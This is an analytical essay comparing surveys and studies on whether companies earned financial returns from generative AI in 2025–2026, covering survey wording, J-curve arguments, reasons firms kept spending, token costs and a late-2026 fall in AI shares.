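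The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The study also finds that profit as a percentage of assets fell by 0.46 percentage points. For the median bank in the data, which has assets of $5.8 billion, that is about $27 million a year. It is hard to see how a bank of that size could have spent so much on generative AI so soon after ChatGPT appeared.

The most serious problem is in Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results. Returns fell before the banks first mentioned generative AI and rose in the quarter when they did. Kikuchi attributes the earlier fall to the cost of preparing for AI. But Kikuchi also writes that adopters and the comparison group should not differ before adoption if the method is valid, and the results fail that test. They could equally mean that banks started talking about AI when their profits were weak and beginning to recover.

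Kikuchi expected large banks to suffer more because their old computer systems are more complicated, but profitability fell more at smaller banks (5.17 points) than at larger ones (1.29 points). Kikuchi attributes the difference to economies of scale, though the figure for larger banks comes from only four adopters. The evidence is too weak to show that AI reduced bank profits at all, let alone that the banks are in the early part of a J-curve.

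### Telling a delay from a lasting lack of returns

Anyone can explain a bad result as the bottom of a J-curve, so the theory is useful only if some result would count against it. One test is to compare companies by when they adopted AI. If returns are merely late, companies that adopted it in 2023 should start to gain before those that adopted it in 2025, and their profits should rise above the level they would have reached without AI. If the early adopters still have no gain after several years, waiting longer becomes harder to justify.

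Whether a company's losses on AI will shrink depends partly on which costs cause them. Integration and initial training are mostly one-off expenses, so a company whose losses come from them can expect better results later. Usage charges, however, grow with the amount of work the AI does. If an agent costs more per customer enquiry than it saves, handling more enquiries will increase the loss unless prices fall or the agent improves.

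Companies can also look for earlier signs, such as the number of cases each employee completes, the error rate and the hours the company pays for. Suppose a law firm's lawyers finish contracts 20% faster with AI, but the firm bills the same number of clients. AI is saving time, and the firm may still profit once it finds more clients or hires fewer lawyers. If the lawyers are no faster after a year of using AI, the firm has no saved time to turn into profit.

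Improvements in AI complicate the comparison. A company that started in 2023 and profits in 2027 may owe its success to better models rather than to its years of reorganising. Researchers can check this against companies that start in 2027 with the same models. If the newcomers do equally well within a few months, the early adopters gained little from their investment. If the newcomers first have to go through the same costly adjustment, the early adopters did build something of value. Researchers also need to keep counting companies that abandon AI, or the average will rise as the failures drop out.

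PwC already has data for a small test of whether returns from AI follow a J-curve. In late 2025, 13% of CEOs reported that AI had raised costs without raising revenue, as companies at the bottom of the curve would. At that rate, the group would include about 46 of the 351 CEOs who answered again in the summer of 2026. If many of the 46 then reported higher revenue or lower costs, while most companies that had reported no change still reported none, that would be modest evidence that returns are delayed. But eight months is a short time for a company to reorganise, so a lack of movement would prove little.

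## Why other executive surveys give different figures

Forty-four per cent of the CEOs in PwC's survey reported that AI had raised their company's revenue or lowered its costs. Other surveys of business leaders put the share who have gained from AI anywhere from 5% to 80%. Much of that range exists because the surveys asked about different things, such as a person's own productivity, a company's profit or the success of one type of software. The figure hardest to reconcile with PwC's is from a survey run largely through central banks, in which at most 11% of executives said AI had raised their company's productivity. Differences in the outcome asked about and the mix of countries could account for about two-thirds of that gap. Question wording probably explains much of the rest.

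### Nine in ten executives saw no effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers added questions on AI to four existing panels of companies that regularly answer surveys about their business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University each run the panel for their own country.

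The American and British teams recruit executives by telephone, so they can confirm each person's job and company before sending any questions. They don't pay participants. Yotzov and colleagues see this as an advantage because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups. The American and British panels also deal mainly with sales, prices and employment, so an executive with strong views on AI has no special reason to join.

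The executives were asked how AI had affected sales volume per employee, a measure of labour productivity, over the past three years. They could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a smaller rise or fall, or no impact. They also forecast the effect over the next three years.

| | No effect, past 3 years | Average effect, past 3 years | Average forecast, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | +0.24% | +2.25% |
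| Britain | 89% | +0.29% | +1.86% |
| Germany | 91% | +0.24% | +0.87% |
| Australia | 79% | +0.49% | +0.92% |
| All four | 89% | +0.29% | +1.44% |

Since 89% saw no effect and a few reported a fall, at most 11% saw a gain. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the share with no impact at "over 80%" in their February abstract and at nine in ten in the March revision.

The averages are estimates, because the executives chose ranges and not exact numbers. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one:

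0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% = 1.5%

Including the roughly 3% who expected a fall lowers this to about 1.4%. The same method suggests that past gains were mostly small. If the 11% of companies with an effect produced the whole average of 0.29%, their average effect was about 2.6%.

Many companies without a gain were already using AI. About 69% of the companies used it in some form, so even if every company that reported an effect was using AI, only about 16% of those using it saw one. Use was often light, though. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI, and 28% didn't use it at all in a typical working week.

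The forecast of 1.4% is about five times the gain of the previous three years, although 60% of executives expected no effect. Yotzov and colleagues defend such forecasts by showing that panel members predict their own company's sales fairly well. In one set of results, a company that expected its sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than another's grew about 5 points faster. This is better evidence for forecasts of next year's sales than for a three-year forecast about a technology that keeps changing. CEOs' predictions in PwC's January 2024 survey also overestimated AI's effects.

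### Perceived gains and gains in revenue

American finance chiefs gave more positive answers at about the same time. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 734 responses collected near the end of 2025, most of them through the CFO Survey and the rest from finance executives connected with Nasdaq, Duke University and a professional association. *AI, productivity, and work*, also by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, stresses that the results concern typical companies that use AI, not the few large suppliers that build it.

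The executives estimated how much AI had changed revenue, employment, costs, output per worker and other items. The smallest change they could report was 1% to 5%. Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. The "perceived" gain is the executive's answer about output per worker. The "implied" gain is the change in revenue minus the change in employment, so a company where AI raised revenue by 3% and employment by 1% has an implied gain of about 2%.

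| Average change due to AI in 2025 | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% |
| Output per worker, as perceived | +1.67% | +2.10% |

The implied gain averaged 0.6% across all companies. The perceived gain was about three times the implied gain at smaller companies and twice the implied gain at larger ones.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delayed revenue and improvements in quality that do not yet show up in sales. For example, a bank that answers customers' questions faster has improved its service, but its revenue won't rise until customers stay longer or buy more. They compare the delay to the productivity J-curve, and cite as evidence that perceived gains for 2025 were close to the implied gains executives expected for 2026, which averaged 1.8%.

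That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same executives supplied both numbers. Someone who overestimates what AI has done for output per worker may also overestimate next year's sales. The difference may also last if employees save time that the company never puts to use. Actual results for 2026 will help decide between these explanations. If AI-related revenue growth rises to around 1.8%, the delay was real. If it stays near 0.6% while executives still perceive much larger gains, they are probably overestimating AI's effect or failing to turn it into sales.

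The CFO Survey also suggests that extra sales mattered more than savings. In 2025, the implied gain was 0.8 percentage points higher at companies that considered product development a very important reason to invest in AI, and the same was true of companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that invested to cut labour costs had no reliable advantage. Non-labour operating costs hardly changed on average, which is consistent with PwC's survey, where nearly as many CEOs reported higher costs as lower costs.

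### Where the 95% came from

The most famous figure is much more negative. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI. They produced the report with Project NANDA, a group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. From January to June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

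This table shows how far organisations got with two kinds of tool. The 95% figure is 100% minus the 5% in the bottom right.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but did not test it. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. A 75% failure rate is still high, but many people know the finding as a 95% failure rate for pilots. The report also describes it this way, stating that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value.

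Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". She also said the research was based on 150 interviews, about three times the number in the report. So the same 5% has referred to organisations with any return, pilots worth millions and pilots that quickly raised revenue.

None of these matches the definition under the chart, which counts a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that paid for itself with a modest saving would not qualify. The appendix defines success differently, as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. The interviewers also had a question about whether the organisation had seen a measurable return on investment from any generative AI, but Challapally and colleagues do not publish how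 many answered yes.

The chatbots also weaken the claim of zero return. Challapally and colleagues set them aside because they mainly help individuals and do not improve company profit. But a $20-a-month subscription needs to save very little paid time to be worth buying, provided the company uses that time. The report also describes organisations that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts.

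The sample is also too small for a precise figure. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 16%. This sample was not random, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their problems with AI may differ from others. They also acknowledge that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

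Like PwC, NANDA stands to benefit if companies follow its advice. Its report recommends AI systems that remember and learn from their users, and names NANDA's own technology among the frameworks that will make these systems possible.

The interviews are more useful than the percentage. A procurement executive at a large drug company described a tool that helps a team work faster and asked, "how do I quantify that impact?" The executive could argue that scientists would get their equipment sooner but could not link this to revenue or costs.

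### Three answers from the same people

The latest survey by the consulting firm McKinsey shows how much the figures depend on the question asked. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey weighted the answers by GDP, as PwC does.

Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of operating profit. About 6%, whom McKinsey calls "AI high performers", credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and described its value as significant.

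These three figures come from essentially the same people in the same five weeks, so differences in country, industry or date cannot explain the large gaps between them. A journalist could use them to write that AI works for most people, for a minority of companies or for almost nobody, and each claim would fairly describe one answer.

McKinsey's 37% falls within the range of 33% to 43% implied by PwC's January 2026 results. But McKinsey's question did not have PwC's 2% cut-off, and 28% of the respondents who used AI at work were middle managers or employees without management duties, who may know little about how AI affects the whole company's profit.

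McKinsey also asked about particular departments. Respondents reported savings most often in supply chain management, where about 41% of those whose organisations used AI there said it had reduced costs. Some respondents who saw no effect on total profit still saw a financial effect in one department, as one would expect if many gains are real but too small to notice in a company's total results.

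The 37% was essentially unchanged from 2025, even though the share of organisations using AI that had expanded it beyond pilots rose from 38% to 44%. Another reason to be careful with forecasts is that 32% of the survey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but only 14% in 2026 reported that it had.

### What Gartner's 44% means

The research firm Gartner surveyed 203 CEOs and other senior executives in April and May 2026. *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 44% had difficulty showing stakeholders, such as investors, that AI had brought financial returns. Coincidentally, PwC's survey also has a 44% figure, but it is the share of CEOs who reported a gain.

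The survey gives some evidence of how hard it is to measure returns from AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies had them. Some of the 44% may have made money from AI without being able to prove it, and some of the other 56% may have had no returns to demonstrate or no investors asking about them. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about seven points.

A larger Gartner survey asked about individual uses of AI. It covered 1,303 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million, according to Greenberg, in *Less Than A Quarter of Orgs Have Scaled AI Across Their Business*. Gartner (2026) announced in September that 40% reported positive returns from software that manages IT equipment and its costs, the best result for any use. For automated code writing, the share was 23%. TechInformed points out that Gartner's public release does not define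 how large a return had to be to count as positive. Greenberg reports that roughly 11% of the organisations did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025, so they could not have calculated a return.

A third Gartner survey, of 204 finance leaders, found that the main gains from AI were in efficiency rather than better business decisions (Bacudo, 2026, *Gartner says CFOs struggle to turn AI into business value*). As in McKinsey's survey, people seem to see improvements more easily in their own work than in the company's results.

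### The surveys side by side

The table uses "any" where researchers set no minimum size for a gain.

| Survey | Respondents | Period | Outcome | Smallest gain counted | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 CEOs, 95 countries and territories | 12 months to autumn 2025 | Higher revenue or lower costs | 2% | 44% |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Nearly 6,000 senior executives, 4 countries | 3 years to winter 2025–26 | Sales per employee | Any | At most 11% |
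| CFO Survey | 734 finance executives, US | 2025 | Revenue relative to employment | 1% for each item | Average gain of 0.6% |
| *The GenAI Divide* | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed | First half of 2025 | Successful task-specific tool | "Marked and sustained" effect | 5% |
| McKinsey, company profit | 1,719 people at all job levels, 97 countries | Up to spring 2026 | Higher EBIT | Any | 37% |
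| McKinsey, own work | Those of the 1,719 who used AI in their jobs | Up to spring 2026 | Personal productivity | Any | 80% |
| Gartner CEO survey | 203 CEOs and senior executives | Spring 2026 | Difficulty demonstrating returns | Not applicable | No figure (44% had difficulty) |

The 80% and 5% figures do not seriously challenge PwC's, because one is about individuals and the other applies a demanding standard to one kind of tool. *Firm Data on AI* does, because it covers whole companies at almost the same time as PwC's survey and its respondents hold similar jobs.

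### From 44% to 11%

Several differences between the two surveys cannot explain why PwC's figure is higher, and two of them should have made it lower. PwC counted only changes of at least 2%, while Yotzov and colleagues counted any effect. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about three years instead of PwC's one, which gave companies more time to benefit.

The share of companies using AI explains little of the gap between PwC's 44% and the 11%. Excluding the CEOs whose companies hardly used AI would raise PwC's figure to about 47%, and counting only users would raise the 11% to about 16%. The gap would shrink from 33 points to 31.

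Company size probably doesn't explain the different figures either. PwC's respondents mostly ran substantial companies, while the British panel includes many with around 100 employees. But Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so large companies count for more. In the British data, a company with ten times as many employees as another is also only about seven percentage points more likely to use AI.

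The choice of outcome explains more of the difference. In PwC's survey, 14% of CEOs reported a gain only because their costs had fallen. Some of those savings, such as lower spending on outside agencies, would not affect sales per employee. Without this group, the share reporting a gain falls from 44% to 30%, all of whom reported higher revenue.

The choice of countries also affects the figures. PwC's survey includes places, such as Hong Kong, where reported gains were far more common than in Europe. In Britain, which both surveys cover, 21% of PwC's CEOs reported higher revenue from AI, while at most 11% of the Bank of England's panel reported higher sales per employee.

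By this rough estimate, the difference in outcome accounts for 14 of the 33 points and the difference in countries for another nine, leaving ten unexplained. Taking these steps in a different order would change their sizes somewhat, and PwC's British figure does not use the GDP weights behind its global one. The unexplained gap is probably larger than ten points, because PwC's higher threshold and shorter period should have lowered its figure.

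Hiring can explain little of the remaining gap. A company that hires more people to handle extra sales may raise its revenue without raising its sales per employee, but 89% of the British panel also saw no effect on employment. Prices may explain some of the gap, because the panel's question was about the volume of sales. A company that used AI only to justify a higher price could report higher revenue to PwC and no change to the Bank of England.

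The wording and layout of the questions probably matter more. The best evidence comes from comparing the CFO Survey with the American panel in *Firm Data on AI*. The Atlanta Fed helps run both, and both questioned senior executives at American companies near the end of 2025. Yet the average productivity gain was 0.24% over three years in the panel and 0.6% in a single year in the CFO Survey. When finance chiefs judged output per worker directly, the gain was about 2%. A gain made in 2025 should also appear in the three-year figure, unless AI lowered productivity in 2023 and 2024.

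Executives who see a list of specific effects may remember improvements they would overlook if asked only about sales per employee. They may also think of how quickly staff finish tasks when asked about "output per worker", and of the accounts when asked about "sales per employee". Baslandze and colleagues also left out anyone who answered "not sure", which would raise the average if those executives had mostly seen no effect.

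Surveys give very different figures even on the simpler question of whether companies use AI, so it is not surprising that they also differ on its financial effects. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American companies used AI in November 2025. In a US Census Bureau survey a month later, the share was 18%. Part of this difference comes from weighting. In the Census Bureau's figures for February 2024, 5% of businesses used AI, but the share rose to 9% when weighted by employment.

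The CFO Survey's revenue figures make PwC's result look less unusual. Baslandze and colleagues counted a gain of 1% to 5% as 3%. If every company with a gain chose that range and none reported a fall, the published averages would mean that 18% of smaller companies and 35% of larger ones reported higher revenue. PwC's 30% is between the two. The difference between the surveys is therefore not enough to conclude that PwC's CEOs exaggerated and the central-bank panels were right.

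The respondents' jobs may also contribute to the difference. Finance chiefs make up about 64% of the British panel and CEOs only 14%. In both the American and British panels, CEOs use AI more often than finance chiefs do, and people who use a tool themselves may be quicker to credit it with results. Yotzov and colleagues could test this by publishing the productivity answers separately for each job. Answers do seem to depend on who responds, since the employees they surveyed in the United States reported an average productivity gain of 0.49% over three years, compared with 0.24% for American executives.

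The Bank of England could settle much of this with an experiment, putting PwC's question to a random half of its panel and its own question to the other half. If the first half reported far more gains, the question would be the cause. If both halves gave similar answers, PwC's higher figure would have to come from its respondents.

### Which surveys deserve most weight

*Firm Data on AI* has the strongest design for judging how common productivity gains are. Its American and British teams confirm who their respondents are, the panels resemble the wider economy, and nobody involved sells AI advice to the respondents. It is less suitable for measuring financial returns in general. A company that saved money without changing its sales or staff would appear to have gained nothing, and an executive who had never tried to measure AI's effect could easily choose "no impact". The true share of companies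 with some financial gain is therefore probably higher than 11%.

The CFO Survey is more useful for estimating the size of the gain, because it separates what executives believe about output from what they report about revenue. That distinction is also a reason for caution about all the other surveys' figures. Executives may be right that AI has made staff more productive, but an investor can infer little about sales from that answer.

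The PwC and McKinsey surveys are reasonable evidence of how many business leaders believe AI has improved their company's finances. Both firms sell advice on AI, yet neither reported rapid progress, and their profit figures are similar. Both surveys rely on respondents' own estimates of AI's effect. Studies based on company accounts avoid this, but have so far given conflicting results.

*The GenAI Divide* is the weakest source of percentages, and it does not prove that 95% of companies or pilots earned nothing. Gartner's CEO survey measures something different.

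Together, the better surveys suggest that between a tenth and two-fifths of companies had gained financially from AI by late 2025. None found that most companies had improved their overall financial results with AI, even where most used it.

Large gains were also rare in all of these surveys. Only 12% of PwC's CEOs reported both higher revenue and lower costs, and 6% of McKinsey's respondents met its standard for high performers. In *Firm Data on AI*, the average productivity gain was so low that only a few per cent of companies could have had gains above 5%.

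## Why companies kept spending on AI

Companies generally kept spending on AI despite weak returns. In the same autumn that 56% of the CEOs PwC surveyed reported no gain from AI, the advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 CEOs, and 68% planned to spend more on it in 2026. A year later, nearly four in five American CEOs surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG said AI was still a top investment priority. A company with no gain so far can have good reasons to continue, though some companies may be following fashion.

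### What the CEOs planned

For *Scaling AI for Success*, Teneo surveyed CEOs of listed companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 400 professional investors, between 14 October and 10 November 2025. The CEOs said that 44% of their AI projects for internal uses had "delivered a tangible ROI" (return on investment), compared with 40% for administration and 39% for customer-facing uses.

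A company can do well even if most of its projects fail, so these figures may be less disappointing than *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) suggests. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on each of ten projects. If four bring in $400,000 each and six bring in nothing, it has turned $1 million into $1.6 million.

For its 2026 CEO Outlook, KPMG surveyed 400 CEOs of large American companies. Nearly four in five said AI spending remained a top investment priority over the next three years, but only 9% said current AI models had been transformational in their organisation, according to Marketplace's *CEOs keep spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). A tool can pay for itself without being transformational, however. EconoTimes' *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas* (2026) reports that 79% of CEOs in the worldwide version, which surveyed 1,400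 in August and September, called AI a top priority. The share had been 71% in 2025 and 64% the year before, according to Wealth Professional's *CEOs double down on AI, talent to navigate turbulence*.

A company can keep AI as a priority and still spend less on it, so dollar amounts are better evidence. Every quarter, KPMG also polls leaders of American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In KPMG's *AI Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), they planned to invest an average of $207 million in AI over the next 12 months, up from $130 million or less in earlier quarters. In the second quarter, the average among 204 leaders was about the same, at $202 million, according to KPMG (2026).

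KPMG sells AI services, and its American chief executive, Tim Walsh, advises some caution about its figures. When Lichtenberg asked him about seemingly conflicting answers on jobs, Walsh replied, "You've got to discount the percentages" (*KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, 2026).

### Small budgets and later gains

The simplest reason to keep spending on AI is that most companies have little money at stake. In the CFO Survey, planned AI spending averaged about 0.25% of revenue. At that rate, a company with $100 million in revenue would save about $250,000 by cancelling all of it.

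This explanation fits large companies less well. Nearly 80% of the CEOs in a KPMG poll in March 2026 were putting at least 5% of their capital budgets into AI, and 41% were putting in at least 10%, according to People Matters' *Despite economic uncertainty, U.S. CEOs say they are spending heavily on AI* (2026). A capital budget is the money a company sets aside for long-term investments, such as buildings and equipment. If a company with $10 billion in revenue has a capital budget of $600 million, 10% of that budget is $60 million. The board will discuss a sum that large, but it is only 0.6% of revenue, and the company could survive losing all of it.

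Companies may also be waiting for gains they expect later. In KPMG's 2026 global survey, 71% of CEOs expected returns from AI within one to three years, and 12% expected to wait longer. But 67% had already expected returns within one to three years in the 2025 survey. If they were right, some of those returns should have arrived by the autumn of 2026, and fewer CEOs should still have been waiting. The share may have stayed high because companies start new projects every year, or because CEOs postponed their forecasts when the returns did not arrive.

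Forecasts of quicker returns look less reliable. In Teneo's survey, 52% of CEOs at companies with revenue below $10 billion expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, compared with 16% at larger companies. PwC's follow-up, about eight months after its main survey, found no increase in the share of companies with gains, though it could easily have missed successful small projects. Walsh said in March that most companies were neither getting a return on AI nor able to see one, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In October, he told Marketplace that companies and investors had expected an immediate return a year earlier and had since learned that AI requires cleaner data and new ways of working. The J-curve would explain such a delay, but AI projects that never pay off would look the same at this stage.

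### Competition and the option to expand

A company may also have to buy AI just to keep its customers. For example, two insurers might each make $10 million in profit before deciding whether to buy AI that costs $1 million. If only one buys it, that insurer wins business worth $3 million in profit from the other. If both buy it, neither wins any business. The table shows the first insurer's profit.

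| | Rival does not buy AI | Rival buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| **First insurer buys AI** | $12 million | $9 million |
| **First insurer does not** | $10 million | $7 million |

Each insurer is $2 million better off if it buys AI, whether or not its rival does. So both buy it, and both end up with $9 million instead of $10 million. Their CEOs could truthfully tell PwC that AI had brought no gain, yet either insurer would lose money if it alone stopped.

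Many CEOs seem to see AI this way. Walsh writes in KPMG's *2026 CEO Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) that they regard AI investments as "required" rather than discretionary. The argument depends on how much business companies can take from competitors by using AI. Waiting would be the better choice for the insurer if it lost less than $1 million in profit by doing so. The investors in Boston Consulting Group's *Building investor confidence in AI strategy* (2026) expected AI to raise profits in most industries without necessarily determining which companies win or lose. If they are right, many companies are overestimating the danger of waiting.

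Early spending can also pay for information. Suppose introducing an AI tool across a company costs $2 million. There is a 20% chance that the tool works and brings in $3 million, and an 80% chance that it brings in nothing. Introducing it straight away would lose $1.4 million on average:

0.2 × $1 million − 0.8 × $2 million = −$1.4 million

If a $100,000 pilot can first reveal whether the tool works, the company can go ahead only if it does. The average result is then a gain of $100,000:

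0.2 × $1 million − $100,000 = $100,000

Four out of five companies that run such a pilot will get no return from it, even though running it was a good decision for all of them. But the pilot is worth its cost only if companies abandon the tools that fail.

Nearly half of the 2,145 senior leaders KPMG polled in 20 countries and territories said their organisation had narrowed, delayed or paused its use of AI agents after running costs began to exceed the value produced, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026). Yet average planned AI spending was $188 million, almost unchanged from the previous quarter. Many companies seem to have moved money between AI projects instead of spending less on AI overall.

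### Are companies following fashion?

Critics suspect that many companies buy AI mainly because others are buying it. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026) reports from a BCG survey that companies were doubling their AI investment and had no plans to pull back even if that year's projects failed. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 79% of leaders said AI would remain a priority in a recession and 76% said it was delivering meaningful business value, but only 7% said their organisation had reached an established return on investment. In the American part of the poll, KPMG's *AI Pulse Survey Q2* (2026), just 26% said the running costs of their AI systems were fully visible, which makes it hard for the rest to judge whether AI is worth the money.

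CEOs may also be spending on AI to protect their jobs. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026*, half of 640 CEOs said their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right". A CEO in that position might prefer a failed AI project to having no project to show the board. But a CEO can also get AI investments wrong by wasting money on them, so the answer does not prove that these CEOs felt pressure to spend.

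Surveys of spending plans cannot show whether CEOs are following fashion or have good reasons to wait for results, because both groups would plan to keep spending. Researchers would need to follow the same companies over several years and see whether spending falls at those whose projects fail. They could also check how companies respond when a rival adopts AI. A company worried about losing customers should respond mainly to rivals that are winning business with AI, while a company following fashion would respond just as strongly to a rival's announcement that it is using AI.

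Comparing listed companies with similar owner-run private companies would also help. Owner-managers spend their own money and have no share price to support, so fashion should influence them less. If their companies spend as much on AI as listed companies do, the critics' explanation becomes less convincing.

### Paying by the token

Many AI services charge for each token, or piece of a word, that the system reads or writes. Suppose a service charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to process an invoice costs 3 cents per invoice, or $30,000 for a million invoices. If the company then has the agent work in ten steps, rereading the documents and writing another 1,000 tokens at each step, the bill rises to $300,000 for the same number of invoices and staff. With a fixed price per user, the bill would have stayed the same.

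TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports on EY's July 2026 US survey about these bills, which covered 534 senior decision-makers between 24 April and 17 May. Among those whose organisations invested in AI, over 80% said their organisations were concerned about token use and its costs, but only about 65% said they monitored it and had clear spending limits. "'AI saves time' is no longer a sufficient business case", said Dan Diasio, who leads EY's AI consulting.

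In EY's survey, 98% of leaders whose organisations used token-based tools said the costs had made them reconsider some part of their approach. Token costs had led more of them to consider a wider rollout (37%) than a narrower one (15%), and more were speeding up deployment (29%) than slowing it down (15%). Some companies may have found cheaper ways to use AI, or decided that the results justified the bill. EY did not publish how many people answered these questions, so the margin of error is unknown.

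Spending had still grown less than companies expected. In April 2025, 35% of leaders expected their organisation to be spending at least $10 million on AI a year later, but in the 2026 survey only 23% reported spending that much. The two surveys may have questioned different organisations. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that about 20% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs such as tokens had constrained their use of AI.

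EY also reports that 98% of leaders saw some positive return from AI. This is consistent with PwC's 56%, because one useful chatbot could count as a positive return but would rarely pass PwC's 2% cut-off.

### How suppliers can grow while most customers gain nothing

An adopter's spending on AI is immediately revenue for a supplier, even if the adopter never earns it back. The company that makes the AI model uses part of the money to rent computing power from companies that build data centres and buy chips. If adopters are disappointed, all these suppliers receive less money, but not always at once. A customer that pays a fixed price per user may have to keep paying until its contract ends, whereas one that pays per token spends less as soon as its staff use the tool less.

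Suppose 100 companies each pay a supplier $1 million a year. Thirty gain from AI and double their spending, 50 see no gain but renew, and 20 see no gain and leave. The supplier's revenue rises from $100 million to $110 million, although 70 of its 100 customers gained nothing. If the 30 successful customers double their spending again the next year and the other 50 leave, revenue still rises to $120 million. The supplier then depends on those 30 customers or on finding new ones.

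According to Yotzov and colleagues, most American companies already used AI in late 2025, so AI suppliers have a harder time finding new business customers and need more of their growth to come from existing ones. Those customers could keep increasing their spending for some time because most started with small budgets. If a company's AI spending starts at a quarter of 1% of revenue and doubles every year, it reaches 2% after three years. That equals a fifth of profit for a company with a 10% profit margin, and few boards would accept it without a clear gain. On these assumptions, suppliers could grow quickly for about three years before most customers needed to see results. Suppliers would have longer if spending grew more slowly. Sales to consumers or investors willing to cover losses could also sustain them.

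Suppliers will not all do equally well. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Software companies lose revenue when customers do this, and some of that revenue may go to the makers of the AI models behind those tools.

### The fall in AI shares

Suppliers have to pay for data centres years before they know how much customers will spend. Their share prices depend on forecasts of that spending, so the shares can fall sharply while revenue is still growing. If a supplier's revenue grows by 30% a year for five years, it reaches 3.7 times its starting level. At 20% a year, it reaches 2.5 times, about a third less. Investors who lower their forecast from 30% to 20% may therefore pay much less for the shares, even if no customer has cut its spending.

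AI shares were already falling in late October 2026. Investors doubted whether nearly $1 trillion of AI spending would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). Lang and Uberti (2026) report in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had plunged. The same week, the AI company Anthropic disclosed soaring revenue, so demand for at least one supplier's AI was growing fast. Rapley (2026) argues in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* that investors still believed in AI but wanted concrete results before providing more money.

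The larger fall came on 5 November, when the S&P 500 share index lost 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). During the day, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell 9% and 15%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12% (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

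Investors had several worries besides returns. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that American voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centres two days earlier. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections also raised the prospect of limits on construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028. Investors were also concerned about financing, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

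The fall is weak evidence about adopters' returns. A ban on new data centres would hurt chipmakers even if every company that used AI were making money from it. Much of the doubt about returns was also about whether suppliers would recover their spending on data centres. They might not recover it even if adopters prospered, for example if competition forced down the price of AI.

The fall may help test the critics' explanation, though. The Teneo, KPMG and EY surveys all took place before it, when enthusiasm for AI was stronger. If adopters now cut their AI budgets even though their projects work as well as before and their suppliers have not raised prices, fashion probably explained much of the earlier spending.
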